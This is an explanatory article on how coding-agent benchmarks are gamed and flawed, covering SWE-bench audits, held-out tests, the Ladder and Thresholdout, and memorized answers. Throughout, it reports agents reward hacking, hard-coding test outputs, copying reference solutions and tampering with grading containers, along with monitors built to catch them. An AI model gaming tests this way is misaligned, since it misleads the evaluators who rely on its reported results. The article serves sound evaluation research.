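In December 2026 the security company Gray Swan published cheating rates from its own 25 scenarios. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* gives 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* adds 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. The scenarios differ from CheatBench's, so the rates aren't directly comparable, but Opus 5.5 is low and Grok 4.7 and Gemini 3.8 Flash are high in both. Comparisons of models that can see the scorer may therefore reflect honesty as well as ability.

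Asking agents not to cheat is an unreliable fix. METR found that telling o3 not to cheat had almost no effect on one RE-Bench task, while Phan and colleagues found that similar reminders can reduce cheating substantially but do not reliably prevent it. The prompt that nearly eliminated GPT-5's cheating on contest problems also gave the model an alternative, which was to stop and report the bad test.

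### What held-out tests catch

Held-out tests are a remedy that doesn't depend on the agent's cooperation. Suppose the leap-year evaluator keeps back four tests, which expect "no" for 2019, "yes" for 2028, "no" for 2100 and "yes" for 2000. Three different programs could pass all the visible tests:

| Program | Visible tests passed | Held-out tests passed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| The full rule | 3 of 3 | 4 of 4 | 0 points |
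| A lookup table that answers "no" for every other year | 3 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 50 points |
| A rule that omits the exception for years divisible by 400 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 25 points |

The lookup table fails on 2028 and 2000 because it has no entry for either year. It gets the other two right only because its default answer happens to be "no". The last program is an honest mistake, but it also produces a gap between the two pass rates. The gap measures how far success on the visible tests fails to carry over to other inputs covered by the same description, but it doesn't measure intent. *Countdown-Code* (2026), a study of reward hacking, notes that passing visible tests while failing hidden ones "is not, by itself, evidence of reward hacking."

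Gabor and colleagues held back up to ten test cases per problem and read the submissions that the tests or a panel of model judges had flagged. Fourteen submissions passed every visible test and failed at least one held-out test. Seven of these were reward hacks, and three used a shortcut that worked for many inputs but not in general. The remaining four were legitimate attempts, three of them too slow and one with a missed edge case. Three of Claude's shortcut solutions passed every test, including the held-out ones, because the original test suite covered the possible inputs poorly. Some agents hard-coded answers so badly that they failed the visible tests as well, so a search limited to high-scoring submissions would miss these attempts.

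Having another model read the code worked better in that study. On the problems with sound tests, GPT-5 raised one false alarm and had no known misses, but those were short contest programs. When Zhong and colleagues used Claude models as monitors, the models caught 86% to 89% of the cheating on contest problems and only 42% to 65% on SWE-bench tasks, where a change can span several files and an agent can offer a plausible excuse such as compatibility with older versions.

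Agents building large programs can score far higher on visible tests than on held-out ones. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build 30 complete systems, from a parser for the JSON data format to an operating-system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combine the same features. Nearly all agents came close to full marks on the visible tests. One Codex run produced a C "compiler" that was a 2,900-line table of stored outputs for the test programs. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones.

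That result came partly from an outer search program, which repeatedly prompted the agent for new versions and selected among them by their scores on the visible tests. An earlier version in the same run was a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out tests, but the search program discarded it in favour of the table. An evaluation's own selection rule can therefore cause overfitting to visible tests.

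Zhao and colleagues call the difference in pass rates the "reward hacking gap", which is an overstated name because they found that deliberate exploits were rare. More often, an agent had built features that worked separately but broke when used together, as in a database that passed 100% of the visible tests and 35% of the held-out ones. The held-out tests are also harder by design, so an agent that had never seen a visible test would probably have a gap too. Subtracting that baseline gap would give a better estimate of how much agents fit their work to the tests because they can see them.

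The paper's follow-up experiment supports this reading. When the agent could also see tests that combined features, the gap fell from 35 points to 9 for the database, grew by 25 points for the C compiler, and barely changed on several other tasks. If fitting to narrow tests had caused all the gaps, broader tests should have closed them. Some of the systems were apparently too difficult for the agents to get right.

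### Rationing the feedback

Held-out tests stay informative only while the agent learns nothing about them. Evaluators who want to give an agent some feedback can limit it by returning a single pass-or-fail verdict or only the names of failed tests, or by capping the number of submissions.

These limits differ greatly in strength. A series of *k* yes/no answers can form at most 2^*k* different sequences, so it reveals at most *k* bits about the hidden tests. A count such as "3 of 10 passed" has eleven possible values and reveals at most about 3.5 bits. A list of 222 named tests, each with its own result, can reveal up to 222 bits at a time. Ma and colleagues gave their agents this last kind of feedback, with no limit on requests, so it is unsurprising that names and results alone were enough for near-perfect scores.

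Even one bit of feedback per submission can inflate a hidden-test score if there are enough submissions. For example, a participant who knows nothing about the subject could submit 500 sets of random answers to a hidden set of 1,000 yes/no questions, learning each time only whether more than half were right. If the participant flips all the answers in each set that gets a "no", a majority vote over the 500 sets will get about 71% of the hidden questions right. The participant would still get only 50% on new questions.

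The count of bits also shows how many tests it takes to prevent this. Let the *n* hidden tests be independent random draws from all the cases that matter. For a program that owes nothing to those tests, Hoeffding's inequality, a standard result in probability, bounds the chance that its observed pass rate is off by more than ε at 2e^(−2nε²). After *k* yes/no answers the agent could be submitting any of 2^*k* programs, so the bound becomes

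2^k × 2e^(−2nε²)

To keep the error within 10 percentage points with 95% confidence, the evaluator needs 185 tests with no feedback, 532 after ten answers and 3,651 after a hundred.

This is a worst-case bound on how misleading a score can become, and it is a poor guide to how useful one bit of feedback is to the agent. For example, an agent choosing between two readings of a task needs only one rejection to switch to the other.

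### The Ladder and the reusable holdout

Machine-learning competitions met this problem before coding agents did. Participants submit predictions, see their score on a public leaderboard, adjust and submit again, until they have fitted their models to the hidden data. Organisers responded by rounding the scores or limiting the rate of submissions, without much theory to guide them. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, proposed a rule with a guarantee. They state it for error rates; in terms of pass rates it works like this:

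1. The organiser picks a step size, say 5 points.
2. For each submission, the leaderboard computes the pass rate on the hidden cases and compares it with the participant's best displayed score.
3. If the new rate is higher by more than the step, the leaderboard displays it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the step.
4. Otherwise it repeats the old score.

Suppose a participant's submissions pass 61.3%, 62.9%, 66.8% and 64.0% of the hidden cases. The leaderboard displays 60%, 60%, 65% and 65%. The participant does not learn that the second submission scored slightly higher than the first, but such small differences are mostly noise. In the example with random answers, nearly every score would lie within a few points of 50%, so the display would stay at 50% and provide no information for the majority vote.

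The displayed score can only rise, and with 5-point steps it has 21 possible values. A thousand submissions therefore reveal at most about 139 bits, compared with 1,000 bits for a thousand yes/no verdicts. Blum and Hardt derive their guarantee from this kind of count. With *n* hidden cases, *k* submissions and a suitable step size, the displayed score is very likely to stay within about (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3) of the true performance of the best submission so far, up to a constant factor. This holds even if the participant studies all the earlier replies before choosing each submission. Because *k* appears only inside a logarithm, extra submissions loosen the bound only slightly. The guarantee covers only the best score, and the leaderboard gives no accurate score for the other submissions.

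Cynthia Dwork and colleagues wanted to let an analyst ask many different questions of the same held-out data. Their algorithm, Thresholdout, appears in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (2015). It needs a training set that the analyst can see, a hidden holdout set, a threshold, a noise level and a budget *B*. For each question, such as "what share of cases does this program get right?", the algorithm does the following:

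1. It computes the answer on both sets and compares the difference with the threshold, after adding some random noise to the comparison.
2. If the difference is below the threshold, it returns the training answer.
3. If the difference is above the threshold, it returns the holdout answer with a little noise added, and reduces the budget by one.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

Suppose the threshold is 5 points. If a program passes 90% of the visible cases and 89% of the hidden ones, the algorithm returns 90%, which the analyst already knew. If a lookup table passes 100% of the visible cases and 50% of the hidden ones, the algorithm returns something like 51% and uses one unit of budget. The analyst therefore uses budget only when finding out that a result was overfitted.

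The method guarantees that, with high probability, every answer is close to the true value for the whole population until the budget runs out. The required holdout size grows only with the logarithm of the total number of questions. The number of overfitted questions is the tighter limit. According to *The Generic Holdout* (2018), the method can handle a number of them that grows with the square of the holdout's size.

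The proof uses *differential privacy*, a limit on how much any single hidden case can influence the replies. In *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, replacing one of *n* cases changes the probability of any sequence of replies by a factor of at most e^(2B/(σn)), where B is the budget and σ is the noise level. With 10,000 cases, a budget of 10 and noise of about 2 points (σ = 0.02), that factor is 1.11, so the analyst learns almost nothing about any one case.

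### Why the guarantees don't transfer to coding agents

Coding benchmarks have far too few tests per task for either guarantee to be useful. SpecBench averages 93 held-out tests per task, which is high for the field. With the same budget and noise, the privacy factor for 93 tests is more than 40,000, which is effectively no protection. For the Ladder, (1/93)^(1/3) gives an error of about 22 points, and the logarithm and constants increase it further. Neither guarantee helps with the median SWE-bench task, which has one fail-to-pass test. The mechanisms would better suit a score averaged over hundreds of tasks, where each task counts as one case and the participant is a developer testing successive versions of an agent.

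Programmers write tests by hand rather than drawing them at random. They often write several for the same function and may leave whole kinds of input unchecked. The three shortcut solutions that passed the held-out tests in EvilGenie did so because of such a gap, and no limit on feedback would have stopped them. A guarantee that the score matches performance on cases like the tests is of little use if the tests resemble each other more than they resemble real use.

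In a prediction contest, the organiser scores a list of answers, whereas a coding agent submits a program that the grader has to run. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) describes how SWE-bench's evaluator relies on test results from a container that the agent's own patch can modify. An agent that controls the reported result doesn't need to learn anything about the tests. The information bounds don't account for this, or for contamination and run-time leaks.

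According to *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015), the number of hidden cases that the Ladder needs grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Agents are easy to copy, and a developer who runs a hundred copies of one and pools their feedback is in the same position as a participant with a hundred accounts.

Limiting feedback also makes honest work harder, because programmers use failed tests to find bugs. Under the Ladder, a repair that raises the pass rate by 2 points leaves the displayed score unchanged. With Thresholdout, the agent learns that its program does worse on hidden cases, but not which cases or why. Neither mechanism corrects for tests that reject correct programs, so both will report an unfairly low pass rate quite accurately.

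## When hidden tests require what the task never states

Jimenez and colleagues tried to screen newly invented function names out of SWE-bench. These names are one case of a wider problem. Programmers usually write tests alongside a repair to confirm that the particular change works. If an evaluator hides those tests, the agent may have to guess any name, message or extra feature that the programmer chose freely in order to pass.

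### Tests written for one patch

Pylint, a Python code checker, includes pyreverse, which draws diagrams of a project's classes. In one SWE-bench Verified task, a user complains that pyreverse ignores type hints, the annotations that declare what kind of value a variable holds. The user gives a small example class and asks for the diagram to show something like `a : String`.

The maintainers' fix added a helper function named `get_annotation`, which the new tests import by name. The issue never mentions it. An agent that puts the same logic in a function called `read_type_hint` may produce exactly the diagram the user wanted, but the import fails and none of the tests in that file run. OpenAI found that many valid solutions fail this way, and calls tests that enforce such details *narrow*.

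A second task concerns SymPy's function `nthroot_mod`, which looks for numbers *x* such that *x*ⁿ and *a* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*. The issue reports that the function omits the solution 0 when *a* is a multiple of *p*. An agent can fix this with a short check. But the original pull request closed three issues at once, and according to its summary, the function "now supports composite moduli" (values of *p* that are not prime). The tests cover all three issues, but the task text contains only one. Models often implement the described fix correctly but fail the tests for the other two issues, which OpenAI calls *wide* tests.

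Adding one sentence with the function's name and behaviour could make the pylint task fair. The SymPy task needs either fewer tests or two more issues in its text, which would make the task bigger. OpenAI has since renamed narrow tests "overly strict tests" and wide tests "underspecified prompts". The second name places the SymPy defect in the text instead of the tests, though either description is reasonable because the defect is a mismatch between them.

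### What the 2024 screening missed

Both tasks had already passed a screening for this problem. To build SWE-bench Verified in 2024, OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 SWE-bench tasks, with three engineers per task, and kept 500 that seemed to have clear descriptions and appropriate tests.

In February 2026 OpenAI reported that it had looked more closely at 138 of the 500 tasks, chosen because its model o3 had not solved them consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every flaw they reported. At least 59.4% of the 138, or about 82 tasks, had serious flaws in their tests or descriptions. About 49 of these had narrow tests, 26 had wide tests and 7 had other problems.

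Those 82 tasks are 16.4% of the benchmark. The 59.4% figure can't be extended to the other 362 tasks, because o3 solved those reliably, so probably few of them are impossible. Their tests could still be too weak. An audit of tasks that models fail would tend to miss weak tests, because a wrong patch that passes counts as a success.

*Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) reports that the developers of Agentless inspected all 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite and found that 10% lacked necessary information, such as a required name or an exact string.

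### Writing the requirements down

After the February audit, OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark whose designers had tried to prevent these failures. Deng, Da and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-Bench Pro*, collected 1,865 larger tasks, 731 of them public. Each task's text has up to three parts:

- The *problem statement* describes the bug or feature in the style of an issue. People rewrote it from the original issue, pull request and commits.
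- The *requirements* list behaviour that the solution must have. People wrote these with the tests and the reference solution in view, so if a test looks for an exact error message, a requirement gives that message.
- The *interface*, where a task needs one, gives the names, locations and signatures of the functions and classes that the tests expect.

One task is to add Google Books as a data source for Open Library, an online catalogue. According to the problem statement, the software should return no result if Google Books finds several matches. The requirements add that it must log a warning in that case, and that a particular file must contain a function named `stage_from_google_books`. Even a highly skilled agent could not infer that exact name from the problem statement.

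Deng and colleagues tested agents with and without these additions. GPT-5 solved 25.9% of the public tasks with the full text and 8.4% with the problem statement alone. Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 22.7% to 8.2%. They attribute the drop to false rejections, since agents with less guidance write more varied solutions and the tests accept only a narrow set.

If that were the whole explanation, the tests would have to reject about two thirds of GPT-5's correct solutions. This is possible, but agents also use a list of requirements to work out which cases to handle and which files to change, so removing it probably lowered the true solve rate too. The experiment can't separate the two effects. Someone would have to read the rejected patches and judge how many satisfied the problem statement. *FeatureBench* (2026) describes a narrower experiment that removed only function signatures and call paths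 from the prompts, and likewise concludes that clear interfaces are critical.

### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

The written requirements did not solve the problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026) estimates that about 30% of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks are broken and withdraws the company's recommendation of the benchmark.

An automated filter checked the instructions, the tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 of the 731 tasks. The flagged tasks then went through two separate reviews. In one, AI agents searched the repositories and ran tests, and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 tasks broken (27.4% of the benchmark). In the other, five software engineers looked at each task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter didn't flag, so both figures exclude any broken tasks among them.

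OpenAI sorts the flaws into four categories:

- *Overly strict tests* enforce details of implementation that the prompt does not give.
- *Underspecified prompts* leave out requirements that the tests enforce and that an agent could not reasonably infer.
- *Misleading prompts* point towards the wrong behaviour or contradict the tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* describes an Open Library task whose text asks for one space where the hidden test expects two.
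- *Low-coverage tests* check too little of the requested feature, so an incomplete solution can pass.

A misleading prompt is worse than a missing detail, because following the instructions guarantees failure. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* (2026), an audit of 100 randomly chosen tasks, gives an example in which the tests require a bug. The developers of flipt, a tool for switching software features on and off, wrote an "is not one of" operator that behaved exactly like "is one of", and their tests required this behaviour. They later fixed the bug, but the benchmark uses the original tests, so an agent that implements the operator correctly fails.

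OpenAI screened all of the public SWE-bench Pro tasks, but only the SWE-bench Verified tasks that one model often failed, so we cannot conclude from 30% and 16.4% that SWE-bench Pro has twice as many bad tasks.

### How agents pass broken tasks

The top score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months, which is too high for all the broken tasks to be impossible. The agents counted 200 broken tasks and the engineers counted 249. If none of these could be passed, the highest possible score would be 72.6% by the agents' count or 65.9% by the engineers' count. A model that scores 80.3% has passed 587 tasks. Even if it solved every sound task, it must also have passed at least 56 broken ones by the agents' count, or at least 105 by the engineers' count.

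Some of this is expected, because low-coverage tests make a task easier to pass. The engineers named low coverage as the main flaw in about 69 tasks (9.4% of the benchmark), and the agent review did so in about 30 (4.1%). But even if the top model passed all of those, at least 36 of its passes by the engineers' count, or 26 by the agents', came from tasks where flaws in the text or the tests should have made passing harder.

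A task is unfair if its tests require details it never states, but an agent may still pass. It may happen to choose the same name as the maintainer, especially if similar functions nearby follow a pattern, or it may reproduce an answer from its training data. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 SWE-bench Verified tasks that its reviewers considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the task text never asked for, and the model's reasoning shows that it had information about the parameter from a later version of Django. Agents have also copied reference solutions from version history or the web.

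In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired the text of 27 tasks for which they had earlier results. Before the repair, every agent configuration they had tried failed the same 18 tasks, so at least one configuration had passed each of the other nine with the defective text.

These passes matter more as models improve. Once a model solves nearly all the sound tasks, it can raise its score only by passing broken ones, and two leading models may differ mainly in how well they guess or remember what maintainers wrote. SWE-bench Verified has reached this stage. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 passed 425 of the benchmark's 500 tasks (85.0%). OpenAI judged 82 of the 500 flawed, which leaves only 418 others, so the model must have passed at least seven of the 82.

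### Tests that accept wrong patches

Tests written to confirm one patch can also be too weak to catch other, incorrect patches. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o write additional tests for SWE-bench tasks. They ran the new tests on the reference solution and the agents' accepted patches. Where the results differed, two of the researchers checked by hand whether the original tests were at fault.

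One task concerns a function in the plotting library seaborn that fits a curve to pairs of *x* and *y* values and must handle missing data. The original test has values missing from both *x* and *y*. One agent's patch removes missing values from *x* and *y* separately and reports an error if their lengths then differ. It passes the original test but fails when only *x* has a missing value.

The study identified 345 wrong patches that the benchmarks had accepted, 176 on SWE-bench Lite and 169 on SWE-bench Verified. Some were accepted because the tests were weak, and others because the harness, which reads test results from a text log, misread the names of some tests whose entries ran over two lines. On SWE-bench Verified, the new tests exposed 92 wrong patches and a corrected log reader exposed 79, with a small overlap. The corrections changed the rank of 24.4% of the entries on the SWE-bench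 Verified leaderboard.

UTBoost found weak tests in only 26 of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) searched more aggressively and strengthened the tests for 50.2% of the 500. It had language models write subtly wrong versions of each reference solution, then wrote new tests to reject the versions that still passed. Of 11,041 patches by the top 30 agents that had passed the original tests, 2,184, or about one in five, failed the strengthened ones. The leading agent's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth.

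Stricter tests can again require things the task never states. To limit this, the SWE-ABS pipeline produces variants that three model judges consider equivalent to the reference solution, and relaxes any new test that rejects one. It also removes checks for exact error messages. Some hard cases remain, such as a Django task that asks for a change in how the software passes a database password to another program. The reference solution converts the password to text first, but 25 accepted patches do not, and all 25 fail the strengthened test because it uses a number as the password.

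The argument for this test is that a careful programmer would know the receiving function accepts only text. But the issue, as the paper summarises it, does not mention that a password might be a number. Whether those 25 patches are wrong depends on how much an agent should foresee without being told, as in the pylint task.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues had a model search for tests that the reference solution passed and Claude Opus 4.8's accepted patches failed. It found such a test for nearly a third of the accepted patches, or 26.8 points of the 85.0% acceptance rate. This method also treats the reference solution as the standard, so it could count a patch as wrong for making a different but reasonable choice.

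METR's *Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) avoids that difficulty by asking project maintainers whether they would accept each patch. Their approval rate, adjusted because they approved only 68% of the human reference patches, was about 24 percentage points below the automated score. Maintainers can reject working code for its style, so the gap does not measure false acceptance alone.

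### Repairing the tasks

An evaluator can prevent some of these errors by writing the description and the tests together. In *GameEngineBench*, La, Jo and colleagues (2026) removed existing features from the code of nine games and other projects built with Unreal Engine 5, and wrote a specification of each missing feature. They produced 110 tasks with 1,114 hidden tests, and linked 1,032 of the tests to the stated requirement each one checks.

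During construction, one model attempted each task and another compared the result with the specification and the tests, looking for tests that were underspecified or too restrictive. The team then revised the task and repeated the process. They also planted errors in the reference solutions to check whether the tests were too weak. The tests caught 550 of the 567 errors, but they would probably catch a smaller share of new ones, because the team had used these same errors to improve the tests.

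Two experts then reviewed 195 graded submissions and upheld every verdict. They initially disagreed about three of the 30 submissions they both reviewed, because the specifications were ambiguous. The best agent solved 46.4% of the tasks, and all eleven agents failed the same 43 tasks. In 819 of the 821 submissions that ran and failed a test, at least one failed test was linked to a named requirement. That link makes it easier to attribute a failure to the agent, but it doesn't prove that the requirement was worded clearly enough. The team had also revised tests and instructions after seeing where the same eleven agents failed. They collected new attempts for the final scores, but the specifications may still suit these agents better than others.

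Evaluators have to repair the tasks in existing benchmarks. Dan and colleagues describe two repairs of SWE-bench Pro. The first, *SWE-Bench Pro Verified* by Zheng, Shang and colleagues (2026), rewrote 102 tasks that public reports and outside audits had identified as flawed, and checked the changes with trial runs by models. It also blocked code-hosting websites and hid leftover test files.

The second is Dan and colleagues' own. They reviewed all 731 public tasks, repaired 391 and discarded 89. The other 251 received only the improvements to the grading software that applied to every task. The table counts each changed task once, by its main defect.

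| Defect | Likely error in the score | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the text does not state | False rejection | 119 | 22 |
| Text contradicts the tests | False rejection | 10 | 5 |
| Text gives away the solution or the tests | Task too easy | 18 | 4 |
| Tests check too little | False acceptance | 1 | 33 |
| Faulty grading software or environment | Mostly false rejection | 228 | 19 |
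| Other | None established | 15 | 6 |

Unstated requirements account for 141 tasks, about 19% of the original benchmark. The largest group does not involve withheld information. In some of those tasks, for example, the grading list included a whole test file, so an unrelated failure in that file could make a correct patch fail.

One repaired task asked agents to make vuls, a security scanner, list the applications on a Mac. The task description told agents to use the name of the application's folder if its proper name was unreadable. Agents did so and reported `Sample.app`, but the hidden test expected `Sample` because the reference solution removes the `.app` ending. No configuration had solved the original task, but all five systems in the comparison solved it once the description mentioned the ending.

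Dan and colleagues repaired the task text and almost never changed the tests, reasoning that weakening a test to fit the text changes what the benchmark measures. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, then wrote a solution from the new text alone, and the team kept the repair only if that solution passed. This is good evidence that the text is sufficient. The review took 23 engineers 404 hours, and the team had to discard nearly every task with weak tests because it did not write new tests.

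*Longtail-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of 202 tasks in less common programming languages, took the other approach and changed the tests. In one task, the original tests required a particular internal format for a piece of text. Three Claude Opus patches that had failed these tests passed the repaired ones without any changes. Repairing the tests leaves the agent's task unchanged, but someone has to decide which solutions should pass.

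On the repaired SWE-bench Pro, Claude Opus 5 solved 99.4% of tasks, and the weakest of the eleven systems tested solved 87.2%. Many of the remaining failures on the old version were evidently caused by flaws in the benchmark. The new scores do not measure how well agents handle vague issues, because the repaired issues are not vague. Memorization may also have raised the scores, since the public solutions are older than the models.

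### When a requirement gives the answer away

Each requirement added to the task text reveals information from the hidden tests or the reference solution. In the pylint task, an evaluator could add only that a function named `get_annotation` must exist. The tests would then import the function, but they could still fail if it took different arguments from the ones they pass. The evaluator could also specify what the function receives and returns, but that would show the agent how the maintainers divided up the work. If the evaluator also explained where pyreverse should call the function and how it should find each type hint, the agent would have little left to do but write out the code.

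Dan and colleagues require the task text to state any behaviour that a hidden test checks, but do not allow it to explain how the reference solution achieves that behaviour. One text they repaired, for the encrypted email service Tutanota, originally told the agent to change the error handling around a particular call in a particular function. The new version says which error the rest of the application should receive when decryption fails. The team discarded tasks whose tests checked how the maintainers happened to write their code, because describing the behaviour could not fix them.

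People applying this rule still disagree. Reviewers rejected the complaints about 45 tasks, and 26 of those complaints were that the text gave away the solution. The original benchmark had a similar rule. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* lists 22 tasks whose text leaked the solution, although Deng and colleagues write that their requirements never do. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* criticizes "requirements inflation", in which the text describes details of the reference solution that no test checks. Those details make the task easier, or at least more constrained, without preventing any false rejection.

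*Longtail-SWE* did the opposite and removed hints. An AI auditor blanked out parts of the description in 56 of the 202 tasks, usually in more than one place.

Ma, Mikek and colleagues tested for leaks more directly. For each SWE-bench Verified task, they wrote a formal specification, a machine-checkable mathematical statement of what the repaired code must do. They then had a model try to reconstruct the reference solution from the specification alone, and normally rejected the specification if the model succeeded. This check shows that the text does not contain the patch, which complements the blind engineer's check that it contains enough to pass the tests.

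Even a specification that passes can help unintentionally, by revealing which functions need changing. Claude Opus 4.8 passed 85.0% of the tasks with the ordinary issue text, 88.2% when told only which files and functions to change, and an average of 95.1% with the formal specifications. So about 3 points of the 10-point gain could have come from knowing where to look, and the other 7 from knowing what the code should do.

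A structured specification in ordinary language raised the pass rate further, to 97.8%, but the search for behaviour that differed from the reference solution overturned passes worth 17.8 points. The clearer text had helped the agent pass the hidden tests, which were still too weak to catch many of the differences.

### Whether agents should have to infer requirements

There is a case for leaving some requirements out. Programmers rarely receive complete specifications, and an agent that works out what a project needs from a vague report is more useful than one that needs everything spelled out. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that real tasks can be underspecified and call the version of their benchmark without requirements "potentially interesting".

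Ma, Mikek and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.8 was not very good at writing formal specifications. When it had to write its own specification and check its code against it, it passed between 83.8% and 85.6% of the tasks, depending on the verification software, which is no real improvement on the baseline of 85.0%. In a separate test, only 56% of its specifications passed an audit by other models. Those that failed usually described some functions correctly but omitted others that the task required.

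The paper concludes that writing a correct specification is the main obstacle, but some of the missing behaviour may have been impossible for the agent to infer. The researchers could see the reference solution and the hidden tests when they wrote their own specifications, while the agent had only the issue and the repository. On a task like the SymPy one, an agent that specifies the reported bug perfectly will still leave out two thirds of what the tests cover.

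A test can fairly require something the task doesn't state only if the agent has some way to find it out. OpenAI's reviewing agents had access to each repository so that they could check whether nearby code supplied a missing requirement. If every similar function in a project raises the same kind of error, it is reasonable to expect a programmer to do the same. An agent can also discover undocumented behaviour by experiment, as in ProgramBench, where it can run the program it has to rebuild. But an agent could not learn the name `get_annotation` from nearby code or by experiment.

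The grading also has to allow for more than one good answer. A programmer who is unsure whether to report `Sample` or `Sample.app` can ask, or can choose one and change it after review. A hidden test accepts only one choice, and the agent can't revise its answer afterward. An evaluator who wants to measure judgement under uncertainty could accept every reasonable reading, or let the agent ask questions and grade what it does with the replies. Otherwise, it can be hard to tell an agent with good judgement from one with a good memory of the project's later code, and the second may score higher.

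*Patch correctness in automated program repair* treats working from an original issue and working from a curated specification as different operating conditions, and recommends that evaluators report where and when any added requirements originated. By that standard, GPT-5's scores of 25.9% and 8.4% on SWE-bench Pro are results on two different tasks. The higher score measures how well the model builds what a detailed specification describes, while the lower score reflects both its ability to work from a short description and its luck in choosing the names and details that the tests expect.

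## Answers the model remembers from training

An agent can choose the name a hidden test expects without relying on luck if the finished code was in its model's training data. Training adjusts a model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine its output, and can enable the model to reproduce text that recurs in the training data. A harness can delete a file or block a website, but it can't change the weights. The fixes that SWE-bench hides have been part of Django, SymPy and other popular libraries for years, and release notes and online discussions describe many of them.

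Dan and colleagues use a strict harness that lets the agent connect only to the server running the model. This stops the agent from downloading a fix but not from remembering one. "Hidden" tests may also be public. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) says it hides its grading tests and reference solutions only while the agent works. It publishes both, so a later model can train on them.

Outside researchers usually can't search a model's training data, so they look for signs of contamination in what it writes.

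### Asking for the fix

The most direct test for remembered answers is to give a model part of a task and prompt it for the rest. In February 2026 OpenAI used GPT-5 to probe GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash on every task in SWE-bench Verified. GPT-5 had the task description, the reference solution and the tests, and could vary its prompts over 15 turns. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the tested models revealed. When it rated contamination as strong, a second judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer.

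All three models reproduced details of some tasks, but the published examples differ in strength:

- Gemini 3 Flash received only the ID `django__django-11099`. It described the problem (Django accepted usernames ending in a line break) and wrote the fix, which replaces `$` with `\Z` in two patterns. The ID gives no clue to any of this, so the model had almost certainly seen the task or the fix.
- GPT-5.2 received an ID and a hint that a login function "shouldn't make a database query when username is None". It named the right file and wrote the right condition, which also checks the password. A programmer could guess the username half from the hint. OpenAI calls this the exact reference solution, but the model put the condition a few lines too early, before the function looks for the username under another field name. The patch could break logins on sites that use an email address instead.
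- Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a comment and four lines of code from Astropy, an astronomy library. The fix had deleted those lines, so they were still in the repository that every agent receives. The prompt had also said what the fix did. This is good evidence that the model remembered Astropy's source code, but weak evidence that it remembered a solution.

OpenAI published examples but did not report a rate. The same probe found fewer and milder cases on SWE-bench Pro, where no model reproduced a complete reference solution.

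In *Schrödinger's Code Repository*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) revealed each SWE-bench Verified issue to a model piece by piece, and human experts judged whether its answers contained anything specific that the prompts had not supplied. For every model, the experts found such content on more than 65% of tasks, and parts of the actual patch or tests on more than 18%. The 65% figure includes tasks where the model named the right file or function but nothing more, which it might have inferred from the issue. A comparison set of tasks that the models could not have seen would have shown how often they infer such details.

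Recall of this kind can establish that a model saw a task. Failure to recall is weaker evidence that it didn't, because a different prompt might have worked. Neither result shows whether the model relies on memory when it is given the code.

### Locating the buggy file

Liang, Garg and Zilouchian Moghaddam (2025), in *The SWE-Bench Illusion*, gave ten models an issue and the project's name, but no code or list of files, and asked which file needed changing. The best model, o3, was right on 76% of SWE-bench Verified tasks. On issues from seven other popular Python projects, including NumPy and pandas, the paper reports a best result of 53%, although its chart shows one as high as 56%.

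A model can find the file without having memorized the fix, because some issues name the file, and anyone who knows Django might guess that a problem with valid usernames is in `validators.py`. Liang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison, excluding issues that contained file paths or import statements. The gap remained, at 70% versus 47% for o3.

They also tested models on newer issues from the SWE-bench projects. The chart shows o3 scoring 59% on these, while the text gives a best result of 68%. With either figure, part of the gap appears within the same projects, so SWE-bench's use of better-known or more neatly organised projects can't explain all of it. But reviewers had selected the Verified tasks for clear descriptions, which make the file easier to guess, and newer issues may concern files that developers added or moved after the model's training.

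*Does SWE-Bench-Verified Test Agent Ability or Model Memory?* (Prathifkumar, Mathews and Nagappan, 2025) compares SWE-bench Verified with BeetleBox and SWE-rebench, two other collections of issues from public projects, and reports much larger differences. The table gives Claude 3.5's success rates in percent.

| What the model received | What counted as success | SWE-bench Verified | BeetleBox | SWE-rebench, January 2025 |
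|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue only | Every edited file | 65.0 | 12.2 | 17.4 |
| Issue only | At least one edited file | 72.8 | 43.0 | 34.9 |
| Issue and list of files | Every edited file | 76.0 | 21.0 | 43.1 |
| Issue and list of files | At least one edited file | 83.6 | 68.6 | 87.2 |

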